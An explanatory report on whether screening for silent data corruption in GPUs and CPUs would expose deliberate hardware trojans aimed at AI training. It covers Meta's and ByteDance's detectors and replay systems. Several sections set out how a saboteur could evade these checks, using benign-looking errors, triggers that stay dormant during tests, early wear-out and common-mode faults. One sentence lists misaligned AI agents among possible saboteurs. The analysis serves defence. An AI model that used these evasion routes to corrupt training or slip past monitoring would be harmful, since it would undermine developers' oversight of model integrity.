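# Would screening for silent data corruption expose deliberate hardware faults?

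## Silent data corruption and deliberate hardware faults

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without raising an error signal. The program keeps running with the wrong number. Most system software relies on the assumption that a broken processor stops. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, described processor cores that had passed their manufacturing tests and later miscalculated from time to time, with no other symptom. Companies that run large fleets of machines now expect to own some of these chips. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that about one chip in a thousand is affected. Operators look for these chips by running tests with known answers, and when they train large AI models they also watch the run for sudden disturbances.

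Operators screen for silent data corruption because of accidental faults, such as flaws in the silicon, wear and the occasional design bug. A deliberate fault is one that someone built in or induced on purpose. The best-known kind is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect it then has. A wrong product from a multiplier doesn't show whether a trojan or a bad transistor caused it. It is an open question whether routines built to find bad transistors would also expose a fault whose maker knew about the routines.

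### One flipped bit

AI models train on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A common number format on these chips has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent *E* and 23 for a fraction *f*. Together they stand for (1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 127). Suppose a chip has to multiply 3 by 0.25. The right answer, 0.75, equals 1.5 × 2^(−1), so *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *f* is 0.5. If one bit of that answer comes out wrong, the damage depends on which bit it is:

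| Bit that flips | Result instead of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10^38 |

All four are valid numbers, so the chip raises no error. Software can easily test for infinity or "not a number" (NaN), but these occur only when every exponent bit is a one, which is rare. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate with one permanent defect at a time, and infinities and NaNs made up 1.01% of the corrupted values. About half were zeros. The rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, in which fraction bits flipped more often than exponent bits. Most of these had several wrong bits, so real errors are often worse than those in the table.

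A defect can cause errors with some inputs and not others. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes a processor on which core 59 computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, but computed 1.1^52 correctly. A file-handling program that used this kind of calculation for file sizes treated non-empty files as empty and left them out of a database.

### Why error-correcting memory does not help

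Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few check bits alongside each word of data. When the hardware reads the word, it recomputes the check bits, and a mismatch shows that something has changed. Common codes can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. The check works because memory is supposed to return exactly what was written to it.

An arithmetic unit computes a new value, so there is no stored copy of the right answer to check it against. If a multiplier returns 0.5 for 3 × 0.25, the memory will store 0.5 with valid check bits. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters, found that error-correcting code (ECC) missed the errors for this reason.

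The direct remedy is to run the computation twice on separate hardware, which doubles the work, or three times if the machine must also correct the error. For matrix multiplication, a checksum test takes less work. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper about computing on encrypted data, lists this method as algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). To check a product *C* = *AB*, the test adds the rows of *A* into a single row, multiplies that row by *B*, and compares the result with the sum of the rows of *C*. If the product is correct, the two match up to rounding. The check multiplies only one row by *B*, whereas repeating the computation would multiply every row of *A* by *B*.

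### How a large model trains

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the model predicts the next piece of text in a batch of examples, and the software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. Finally, the software moves each parameter slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and the next step begins.

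A single chip would take too long to train a large language model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs. Usually, groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model and work on different examples. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients, *g* = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*, and all apply the same *g*, so the copies stay identical.

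Averaging gradients across groups dilutes an error but also spreads it to every copy of the model. If one of a thousand groups reports 0.5 for a gradient entry that should be 0.75, the average moves by 0.00025, which nobody will notice. If that group instead reports 2.55 × 10^38, the average is still around 10^35, and the run is wrecked. Meta's 2025 account of its detection methods describes corrupted gradients that stay within normal numerical bounds, so the whole cluster uses them as if they were correct and training only seems to progress.

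Engineers monitor a training run mainly through two logged quantities, the loss and the gradient norm. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of all squared gradient entries, and it measures the overall size of the update. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and anything else needed to resume from that point. A checkpoint saved after an error contains that error.

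### The layers of defence

A chip on its way into a training cluster, and then at work there, meets roughly these layers in order:

1. In the factory test, the manufacturer applies test patterns and sample workloads at set voltages, frequencies and temperatures, and a defective chip that passes is a test escape.
2. During burn-in, the manufacturer or the buyer runs the chip under stress before real work begins, so that weak parts fail early.
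3. In periodic fleet tests, also called fleet screening, the operator runs computations with known answers on every machine, either out of production (while the machine is withdrawn from work) or in production (in short bursts beside live work).
4. Monitoring in the run means that software looks for NaNs, jumps in the loss and abnormal gradient norms.
5. In deterministic replay, engineers repeat a computation under conditions in which healthy hardware must give bit-for-bit the same result, and look for the chip that differs.
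6. A checkpoint rollback restarts training from a saved earlier state.

The order of the final steps can vary. Lockwood's practitioner's note, *silent data corruption*, describes restoring a checkpoint and recomputing to see whether the odd behaviour returns, which combines a rollback with an informal replay.

Factory tests, fleet tests and replay compare a result with a correct answer, while monitoring compares it only with what a healthy loss curve is expected to look like. Fleet tests give more certain results but have limited coverage. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Meta's early paper on the subject, notes that corruption tends to depend on the data and that every hour of out-of-production testing reduces capacity, so no operator tests every input on every machine.

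How often errors occur on a defective chip also matters. Zheng and colleagues define the occurrence rate as the fraction of repeated runs of the same computation in which the chip gives a wrong result. Among the defective GPUs they studied, the rate ranged from 100% down to one in a hundred million.

### Who could cause a deliberate fault, and when

The earliest opportunity to insert a hardware trojan is during chip design. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, consider the designer the most dangerous party, because a designer knows the circuit from inside and can choose an activating input so rare that a test is unlikely to include it. They rate the threat of trojan insertion from 0 to 10. Collusion between the designer, the integrator (who combines circuit blocks from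 several firms) and the manufacturer scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scores rank the cases but do not measure how much worse one is than another.

Rekhi and colleagues think sabotage is harder for a manufacturer, which must fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspection may find it. But some sabotage relies on ageing. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) supposes that a malicious foundry or block supplier alters the multiply-and-add unit so that it wears out early. The chip computes correctly at its final test but starts making errors later, in use.

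After delivery, whoever controls a chip's firmware (the low-level software that operates it), supply voltage or clock can cause faults deliberately. Pushing the chip outside its safe electrical limits makes it miscalculate. Ordinary defects already appear and disappear with changes in voltage, frequency and temperature, so the same person could presumably also choose when a marginal chip fails.

Software alone can also cause faults, at least in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells repeatedly until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* reports that researchers there did this to a GPU and cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. ECC does help here, and NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, recommends switching it on. But the University of Toronto's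 *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that ECC can slow machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. The article also reports the researchers' warning that attacks with more bit flips might still get through.

The stage at which a saboteur introduces a fault determines which layers of screening it has to pass. A trojan added during design has to pass all of them. A firmware change made in the data centre comes after the factory test, so that test can't catch it. A Rowhammer attack leaves the chip calculating correctly, so a later test with known answers may find nothing wrong.

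In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as actors who might occupy these positions, and consider states the most likely. They say sabotage of AI systems is unlikely at present, but expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

### Two aims

Some attackers would be satisfied with general degradation, such as a model that learns more slowly or ends up worse, or a cluster that wastes months of computing on a failed run. Others would want a specific effect, such as a particular behaviour in the finished model or a particular wrong answer on a particular occasion. Banerjee and Aarne make the same distinction for AI systems in general, calling the first sabotage and the second subversion. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat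 Landscape* (2025) names trojans in accelerators as a possible means of achieving either.

*Evil from Within* (2023) describes a hardware trojan with a targeted effect. The trojan sits dormant in an accelerator and, while a finished model is running, replaces selected parameters so that the model gives wrong predictions only when a trigger is present. It has to be programmable after delivery, because the model usually does not exist yet when the chip is made. The same attack seems even harder during training, because the parameters change at every step and a prepared replacement becomes outdated. A fault meant only to degrade the model in general would not need this precision, but it would have to do enough damage to be useful to the attacker, and that damage should show up in the loss curve.

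### Alarm, device, intent

Catching a deliberate hardware fault could mean that an alarm sounds, that engineers find the faulty device, or that someone suspects intent. Some of these can happen without the others.

Engineers can detect a problem without being able to identify the faulty device. Zheng and colleagues report that a loss spike from a bad GPU looks the same as one from a software bug, so engineers often spend days or weeks checking the software first. The usual synthetic stress tests then miss more than 60% of the defective GPUs. However, ten of their 23 GPUs were found in offline tests without first having disturbed a live run.

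Finding the faulty device does not reveal much about why it failed. Ordinary maintenance has no step for attribution, which means establishing whether a fault was accidental or deliberate. Mitra and colleagues report that most chips replaced at Google never get a full diagnosis, because swapping them is cheaper. That is sensible for an isolated defect, but if the fault is in the design, the replacement chip has it too.

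### Looking benign and staying quiet

A saboteur who knows the layers of defence has two broad ways around them.

A deliberate fault can look benign if its errors are small enough to pass for the ordinary noise of training (0.75000006, or even 0.5 diluted among a thousand groups) or, if noticed, resemble a common defect or a software bug. Accidental faults can look benign too. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that SDC may behave like harmless numerical noise.

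The fault can also give correct results during tests, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger, the wear has not set in yet, or the attacker has temporarily switched the fault off.

A saboteur would want a fault that both produces benign-looking errors and stays inactive during testing, because each evasion works against different layers of screening. Errors that look benign get past monitoring, but a test that compares every bit will catch them, even in the last decimal place. A fault that stays inactive during tests with known answers will pass them, but its damage is not hidden once it becomes active in a live run.

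Deterministic replay looks like the layer that could beat the combination, since it repeats the real computation on the real data and compares exact bits. But engineers normally start a replay only after something has looked wrong, so a fault that looks benign may never trigger one. Replay also needs a healthy chip for comparison. If both chips carry the same trojan and both meet its trigger condition, they will produce the same wrong answer, which is called a common-mode fault.

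### What the published work claims

No published study seems to directly address whether screening for silent data corruption would expose deliberate faults. The chip-security literature mostly deals with keeping tampered hardware out. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the countermeasures from design through manufacture and concluded that no single one gives sufficient protection. At a NIST event in January, speakers from Google and Microsoft stressed that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic, according to a summary by Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*. Such checks guard against counterfeits, but an authentic chip with a trojan from its own designer would pass them.

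Banerjee and Aarne come closest to this question in a passage on attackers who add random noise to a model's weights (its parameters). They consider this easy to detect because developers save checkpoints throughout training and record the loss at each one, so a sudden degradation stands out against the expected curve. That argument is convincing for a single, large change to stored weights. It applies poorly to a faulty chip that has made small errors since the first day, because there is no clean stretch of curve to compare with. They also propose cryptographic signatures on checkpoints to guard against attackers who swap one set of weights for another. These have a similar limit here, because a signature proves only that nobody altered the file after the cluster saved it, and the chip's errors would already be in the weights by then.

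Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on the training infrastructure, such as bugs that slow development, outside the scope of their report, but they consider such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an AI arms race between the US and China.

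## What scheduled fleet tests find and miss

Until a few years ago, operators stopped running dedicated tests on a server processor once it began real work. The manufacturer tested the processor, the firm that assembled the racks ran them for some days, and the operator added a burn-in of a few hours to a couple of days. After that, the operator relied on the machine to report its own errors. A core that miscalculates silently reports no error, so Dixit, Boyle and colleagues concluded in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) that Meta had to keep testing its machines throughout their service. They describe about three years of this testing and give figures on what each test caught.

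Google had found processor cores with the same problem and called them "mercurial". In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported a few of them per several thousand machines and attributed them to minor manufacturing defects. The errors could look like software bugs, and engineers noticed some only after a small, valid code change made a program rely heavily on a rarely used instruction. Hochschild and colleagues said they could infer little about root causes because Google had limited knowledge of the underlying hardware and no access to the test structures that chip makers use. An operator with so little information can take a bad core out of service but cannot tell whether the fault was accidental or deliberate.

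Alibaba's engineers published a study of their own production CPUs in 2023. According to Zheng and colleagues, the silent faults turned up mainly in early stress tests. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study also led to Farron, a mitigation system that prioritizes some tests and controls the processor's temperature. Temperature matters because a marginal circuit may compute correctly when cool and wrongly when hot.

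### Three detectors at Meta

Meta runs its out-of-production tests with a tool called Fleetscanner when servers leave production for firmware upgrades, operating-system upgrades, reinstallation or repair. Engineers first move the work off the machine, which they call draining. Fleetscanner then picks tests that suit the type of machine and the time available, runs them for some minutes, and compares the outputs with reference values. Machines that pass return to production, while those that fail go to a quarantine pool, where engineers study the failures and refine the tests. The tests come partly from chip vendors and partly from Meta's own experience, and many are instruction sequences that match a known defect or family of defects.

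In 2022, Meta reported an average of 180 days between scheduled tests of the same machine. In 2025, it reported that a pass over the whole fleet took 45 to 60 days. A core that starts to fail the day after its test can corrupt data until the next one.

Ripple, the in-production tool, shortens the wait by testing machines while they work. It runs test instructions beside the live workload in bursts of at most a few hundred milliseconds. Meta's engineers first measured how much it slowed each kind of workload, then set the length of the bursts and the number of cores accordingly. Ripple is always on, and in 2022 it ran about 2.5 billion tests a month. When engineers find a new failure pattern on one machine, they can use Ripple to look for it across the whole fleet within a couple of weeks.

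These totals are spread over millions of machines, so the two tools leave almost all of each machine's computation unchecked. By 2022 Fleetscanner had run for about 4 billion seconds over roughly three years. If the fleet had only one million machines, that would be a little over an hour per machine. Ripple's 100 million seconds a month come to at most 100 seconds per machine each month.

Hardware Sentinel, the newest of the three Meta detectors, runs no tests and instead analyses application exceptions visible to the operating system, looking for anomalies tied to a particular core. Meta says it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%, but doesn't define what the percentage measures. The method depends on corrupted values sometimes causing programs to raise exceptions. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that miscounted while a program was calculating how much text to send to each part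 of a model. The program stopped later because two arrays no longer matched in size.

An accidental fault corrupts whatever passes through the defective circuit, which sometimes includes counts or memory addresses. Someone designing a fault could make it alter only the fractional numbers that make up most of a training computation. This would cause few exceptions, so Hardware Sentinel, which relies on exceptions, would be less likely to detect it.

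### What Meta's comparison counts

Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on the faults that at least one of them had found:

| Found by | Share of detected faults |
|---|---|
| Both tools | 70% |
| Fleetscanner only | 23% |
| Ripple only | 7% |

Ripple took about 15 days to detect the 70% that both tools can find, and Fleetscanner took about six months. Meta said in its 2022 announcement that opportunistic testing alone could detect the other 30%. This is imprecise, because the 30% includes the 7% that only Ripple found. The faults that only Ripple found appeared when a core switched rapidly between test instructions and other work, and long, uninterrupted tests didn't trigger them. The faults that only Fleetscanner found presumably needed longer, more intrusive tests that can't run while a machine is doing other work.

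The comparison covers a large subset of one family of CPU defects, and Dixit and colleagues observed that the split varies with the type of defect. It was also made when Fleetscanner took about six months to test the whole fleet. Fleetscanner now does so every 45 to 60 days, so Ripple's head start is probably smaller.

A more serious limit is that all the percentages are shares of detected faults, so they leave out any fault that both tools missed. The overlap between the tools allows a rough estimate of how many there were. Ripple found 70 of every 93 faults that Fleetscanner found, about three quarters. If Ripple also finds three quarters of the faults that Fleetscanner misses, then the 7 faults that only Ripple found come from a pool of about 9.3, and both tools missed about 2.3 faults for every 100 detected.

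That would be a small remainder, but the calculation assumes that faults that escape Fleetscanner are no more likely than others to escape Ripple. Meta's engineers adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so if Fleetscanner's instruction sequences never exercise a defect, Ripple's may well not either. In that case the true remainder is larger, by an unknown amount. The estimate also doesn't apply to a fault designed to avoid both tools.

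The figure of one faulty chip per thousand is similarly limited because it counts only devices that somebody caught. It comes from Meta's experience and is a thousand times higher than the one in a million that earlier studies assumed when they modelled faults on cosmic-ray errors. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers in Athens and at Meta, notes that there is no public data on how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results.

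### Three scores for GPU diagnostics

The newest evidence comes from ByteDance, where overlapping teams of engineers published three papers on training failures and defective GPUs between October 2025 and July 2026. Their findings appear to conflict. In one paper, the standard diagnostic suite for NVIDIA's GPUs flags about 70% of the truly defective devices, a share known as recall. In Zheng and colleagues' experience, however, the usual synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

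That second figure comes from three tools. Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), NVIDIA's diagnostic suite, found 30% of the confirmed defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, an open-source stress test, found 20%. PEPPA-X, a research method that searches for the inputs that make a program most vulnerable to silent errors, found the most, 37.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also tried Meta's Hardware Sentinel on GPUs, and it found 17.5% of the defective ones. The four percentages can't be shares of the 23 GPUs that the team dissected, because 30% of 23 is 6.9. The smallest group that gives a whole number of GPUs for all four is 40, which is also how many defective GPUs the team's own diagnosis system, SDCHunter, had identified by then. So the tools were very probably tested on the GPUs that SDCHunter had found. This doesn't undermine the other tools' low scores, but it makes SDCHunter's 100% less informative, because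 the test would have left out any defective GPU that SDCHunter had missed.

The 70% figure has less evidence behind it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in one sentence about EUD in the company's production environment, without an accompanying GPU count. Lei and colleagues repeat the figure but cite that paper for it, so theirs is not a second measurement.

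Lei and colleagues then ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight machines that had already produced silent errors in training. The diagnostics caught two of the eight, or 25%. One of those two had a matrix-multiplication fault so obvious that all four online checks in the comparison also caught it. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap between 25% and 70% to earlier screening, since ByteDance puts every GPU through strict offline stress tests before it enters the training cluster, and all eight machines had passed.

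Suppose 100 defective GPUs arrive and initial diagnostics catch 70 of them. The other 30 go into service. When these later cause trouble and engineers rerun the same diagnostics, the tests will catch very few, because the remaining GPUs have defects that the tests tend to miss. Any they do catch will be due to luck or to defects that have worsened since.

| Test | Result | GPUs in the comparison |
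|---|---|---|
| EUD (Wan and colleagues) | 70% found | ByteDance production, number not given |
| Vendor diagnostics (Lei and colleagues) | 2 of 8 found | machines that had passed offline tests and later failed in training |
| EUD (Zheng and colleagues) | 30% found | confirmed defective GPUs, probably 40 |
| GPU-Burn (Zheng and colleagues) | 20% found | same list |
| PEPPA-X (Zheng and colleagues) | 37.5% found | same list |

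Zheng and colleagues' group includes both defective GPUs that burn-in caught and others that had worked for a year, so all the results may be correct. The low figures are the useful ones for an operator whose cluster has already passed intake tests, because they concern the kind of GPU that is still in the cluster.

The tests also tend to be weakest when the hardware is new. Wan and colleagues complain that diagnostic tools lag behind the rapid evolution of GPUs. A cluster built on the latest chip therefore starts its first large training run before its tests have matured.

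### Errors that need the right numbers

Stress tests miss so many defective GPUs partly because most of these GPUs compute most things correctly. The tests rely heavily on long loops of matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues recorded the routine in which each of their 23 GPUs first showed an error, and only four failed first in plain matrix multiplication. Another four failed first in a routine specific to models that route text to specialised sub-networks, and three in the attention routine, which relates the words of a text to each other. The rest failed first in normalisation, averaging and various in-house routines, with two GPUs for each routine.

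A test can also miss a fault because of the number format it uses. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six formats on four GPUs with faults in that operation. All four GPUs gave correct results in both 16-bit floating-point formats, but each failed in at least one other format, mostly at 32 or 64 bits. Large-model training does most of its multiplication in a 16-bit format, so a tester who reasonably used only that format would have passed all four GPUs.

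Even within one number format, the size of the inputs can determine whether a defective GPU produces errors. Zheng and colleagues repeated 32-bit matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs while varying the range of the input values. Two of the GPUs produced errors in every range. The third did so only in certain ranges, and those errors were smaller than 0.001.

Lei and colleagues found the same thing on a different GPU, which they knew was faulty, in an experiment that also shows how erratic these faults are. They trained a small language model on it 50 times with identical settings, and one run diverged from the others. They traced the error to matrix multiplication and repeated the operation that had failed 920,000 times. It was nearly always correct, but when it was wrong, the result was close to zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. When they multiplied the inputs by various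 constants, errors occurred in some numerical ranges and never in others.

Another of their cases had an even narrower cause. Execution unit 94 of the GPU (a block of processing cores) gave wrong results only when its matrix cores ran one particular multiply-and-add instruction. The vector cores in the same unit gave correct results on the same inputs.

A test can therefore run the right routine and still miss the defect. The Meta processor got 1.1^52 right and 1.1^53 wrong, so a test that computed only 1.1^52 would have passed it. Even a test built to resemble the real job has this weakness. In one that Wan and colleagues describe, every machine loads the same preset weights into a small model with the same structure as the one in training, then runs one training step on a fixed input. The machines' outputs are compared bit by bit. This test runs the right routines, but on only one set of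 numbers, and a training run of several months uses vastly more.

Ordinary hardware monitoring doesn't catch the faults that scheduled tests miss. Zheng and colleagues ran the same work on defective and healthy GPUs and found no difference in error registers, performance counters, clock speed or thermal behaviour.

### Errors that come late, or stop for a while

In ByteDance's records, a quarter of the silent faults were found during burn-in. Another quarter appeared within the first two months of service, a tenth within six months, and the remaining 40% around a year after deployment. Once a GPU starts making errors, its error rate usually rises. Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to wear, and the vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance in the arithmetic circuits until they miscalculate.

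Wear is plausible, but the dates alone don't prove it. They show when somebody first noticed an error, and some of these GPUs erred so rarely that a fault present from the first day might well have gone unnoticed for a year. Dixit and colleagues have cleaner evidence, though from a single device. They ran the same sequence of computations on it daily, and it gave correct results for six months before it failed.

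A clean burn-in is weak evidence that a chip will keep working correctly over the following year. If a saboteur altered an arithmetic unit so that it wore out early, the chip would have the same history as many of ByteDance's defective GPUs, so a failure in its eleventh month would look normal to an engineer.

Some faults also disappear temporarily. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU for which the diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault. After they rebooted it, it passed every offline test. A month later the silent errors returned, and the tool reported the same fault. Operators who test machines during maintenance can miss such faults, since maintenance often includes a reboot.

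Testing can also change how often a fault causes errors. Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to two defective GPUs to catch errors as they happened, and the error rate fell. They think the code changed the timing inside the chip. Diagnostic tools can have side effects too. Wan and colleagues traced a training slowdown to one such tool, EUD, which had removed a frequency lock on some GPUs and left them running at an unexpectedly low clock speed.

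### What a saboteur could copy

Many of these accidental faults escaped the tests because they appeared only with certain values, with an unusual number format, or after a year of use. A saboteur could choose any of these conditions as the trigger for a deliberate fault. So there is little doubt that a chip can compute wrongly, pass today's scheduled tests and stay in service.

It is much less clear how hard it would be to deliberately design a fault that escapes testing. The defects in fleet records are what remained from a huge number of random flaws, most of which factory tests caught. A saboteur has only one design, or a few, and must choose the trigger long before knowing what tests the chip will undergo.

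How much a saboteur knows about those tests depends on who wrote them. Anyone can read GPU-Burn's code, and Intel has released its own data-centre diagnostic tool. NVIDIA supplies the diagnostics for its own chips, so an insider at a chip designer might know the vendor's suite well, or have helped to write it. An operator's own tests are harder for outsiders to predict. Meta combines proprietary tests with vendors' tests, keeps revising them, and gives Ripple's tests varying seeds. A saboteur outside Meta couldn't rule out that one of 2.5 billion tests a month would set off the fault. The size of that risk depends mostly on how narrow the trigger is.

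A fault meant to spoil training in general can't have too narrow a trigger, because it has to go off often enough on ordinary training data to do some harm. Tests that use real workloads would then tend to set it off too. ByteDance caught ten GPUs offline before they disturbed a live run, all with tests that ran production workloads and checked the numbers. A saboteur who wants one specific effect and can feed the chip a special input at the right moment is less constrained, because the fault can stay dormant on all ordinary data, including the tester's.

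Fleetscanner may be easier to evade than Ripple because it tests drained machines around the time of an upgrade or repair, and a fault could in principle be designed to stay dormant then. For instance, it might activate only after several days of uninterrupted operation. The rebooted GPU at ByteDance showed a similar pattern by accident. Ripple tests in bursts during live work, so a fault that is active for the work is likely to be active for the test too. To go undetected, it would have to activate only on data that the tests don't use. Meta built the two tools to complement each other against accidental defects, and the combination should also make things harder for a saboteur.

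A trojan added during design sits in every chip of that model, whereas accidental defects are usually isolated. In Wan and colleagues' experience, an incident of silent corruption typically involves a single faulty machine, and Zheng and colleagues describe defective GPUs as rare and independent of each other. If a test at Meta happened to trigger the trojan, engineers could run the same test across the fleet within a couple of weeks, and thousands of machines would fail in the same way. That would at least point to a design flaw and give engineers strong reason to examine the circuit.

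A test that checks a machine against a reference answer works only if that answer is right. Wan and colleagues' small-model test compares machines only with each other, so if they all shared a trojan, they would give the same wrong answer and all pass. To catch this, an operator would need reference answers produced by a different make of chip or worked out mathematically. The operator couldn't always require a bit-for-bit match, because different hardware may round differently.

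We can't tell from fleet records whether a deliberate fault has already occurred. A fault is recorded only if it causes a test to fail or visibly disrupts some work, whether it came from a flaw in the silicon or from a person. The closest published case is a GPU that Lei and colleagues call highly suspicious. Their monitoring software flagged it six times in a month for abnormal numerical deviations, but offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce the fault. The cause is most likely an ordinary defect that appears only under very specific conditions, but a well-made deliberate fault could leave the same record.

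## What monitoring, replay and rollback catch during training

A GPU that has passed its tests may spend months in a single training run. During the run, the operator can detect a fault in two ways. Engineers can wait for something odd, such as a jump in the loss or a crash, and then look for the cause, or software can check part of the arithmetic even when nothing looks odd. For accidental faults, the choice is largely a matter of cost. The choice matters more if someone designed the fault to look benign, because errors too small to disturb the loss never prompt engineers to look.

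### How developers noticed corruption in real runs

While training its Llama 3 models on 16,000 GPUs, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. It attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption in a GPU, according to Zheng and colleagues, which works out to roughly one every eight days. Google, which trained its Gemini models on its own accelerators, reported a silent corruption event every one to two weeks. It uses deterministic replay to isolate the wrong computation but has not published how. Neither figure includes corruption that nobody noticed.

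In a case ByteDance has described in more detail, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, but the third and fourth looked normal. The engineers suspected the hardware, because a bug in the code usually appears at the same point each time. The loss also spiked in four of the later runs, at quite different steps. The engineers then stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. In another ByteDance run, on about 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues show the loss and gradient norm spiking, then behaving normally after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

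In both cases the errors were large enough to show in the curves, which is unusual. When Zheng and colleagues compared detection methods on GPUs confirmed to be defective, monitoring the loss and gradient norm caught only 25% of them. The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter updates, keeps running averages of past gradients. A monitor that raises an alarm when these averages exceed calculated bounds caught 50%.

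*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on about a thousand GPUs in which a software bug occasionally corrupted a few rows of the table that turns words into numbers. The bug was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several parallel threads finished first. One step after the corruption, the loss differed from that of a clean run by only about 0.00001. The gradient norm eventually set off an alert, but developers then spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause. The bug had been in PyTorch, a widely used training library, for seven years. A hardware fault that corrupted the same few numbers would have changed the loss and gradient norm in the same way.

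Monitoring the loss misses faults that look benign, because it relies on a visible symptom. Engineers also can't use it to identify which GPU to remove, because that requires a correct result to compare with.

### Making two computations comparable

In ordinary training, two healthy GPUs doing the same computation often disagree in the last digits, because the order of additions affects rounding. One GPU's result is therefore not an exact reference for checking another's. The 16-bit format common in large-model training, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store even whole numbers but no odd ones. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the two ones are added first, the result is 258. Formats with more digits have the same problem on a smaller scale.

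The order of additions changes constantly in a large cluster. Threads on a GPU finish in varying order, and when a network card fails, the communication software reroutes traffic and adds up the gradients in a different sequence. Zheng and colleagues found that the network layout alone shifted the loss noticeably. Running the same job at a different scale shifted it even more, and by more than a faulty GPU did. This noise helps a saboteur, because nobody can call a tiny discrepancy an error when healthy runs differ by as much.

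Deterministic training removes the noise. Engineers fix the random-number seeds, force each routine to add in a set order and stop the network software from changing its communication pattern. Google did this for an earlier language model, PaLM, so that resuming from any checkpoint reproduced the original run bit for bit. ByteDance keeps these settings on during production training. It had to rewrite some routines to avoid slowing training down, but with those changes Zheng and colleagues measured a change in step time of less than 0.01%. Debugging took 70% less time.

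### SDCHunter: replay after an alarm

SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built on deterministic training, starts when a live job goes wrong, for example when the loss spikes or a program stops with an unexpected error. It works in two phases.

In the first phase, SDCHunter narrows the search to a group of GPUs. It goes back to a recent checkpoint, divides the groups that hold copies of the model into two halves, and gives both halves the same training data, so every group in one half has a counterpart doing identical work in the other. Within a group, the model's layers are spread over several GPUs, which pass intermediate results along a chain. SDCHunter hashes these results (a hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes) and compares the hashes of matching groups. If two groups disagree and no majority shows which is right, a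 third set of healthy machines repeats the work. The replay covers fewer than 100 steps and slows them by about 3%. Engineers can then remove the suspect machines, and training resumes within an hour.

The second phase runs offline while the rest of the cluster trains. The suspect group and a healthy group replay the step that went wrong, and SDCHunter hashes the intermediate results of every layer. The first mismatch shows which routine failed and which GPU ran it. Checking after every routine adds almost 700% to the running time, which is impractical on a whole cluster but acceptable on a few machines. Repeated replays then confirm the diagnosis, usually within another hour.

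By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs in production. Its comparison is exact but starts only after an alarm, and a fault that looks benign is unlikely to trigger one. Zheng and colleagues describe continuous checking as future work.

The fault also has to recur during the replay. At the lowest recorded rates, around one in a hundred million, a window of under 100 steps seems unlikely to catch the GPU unless the faulty operation runs a huge number of times in each step. A deliberate fault could be even harder to reproduce. If a counter inside the chip triggered it, for instance, replaying the same data would not trigger it again.

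SDCHunter also needs at least one healthy copy. If every copy is corrupted in the same way, Zheng and colleagues fall back on known good machines and the vendor's diagnostics. This fallback is weak against a trojan built into the design, because a "known good" machine of the same model has the trojan too, and the diagnostics come from the chip's designer.

### OpGuard: exact comparison of two runs

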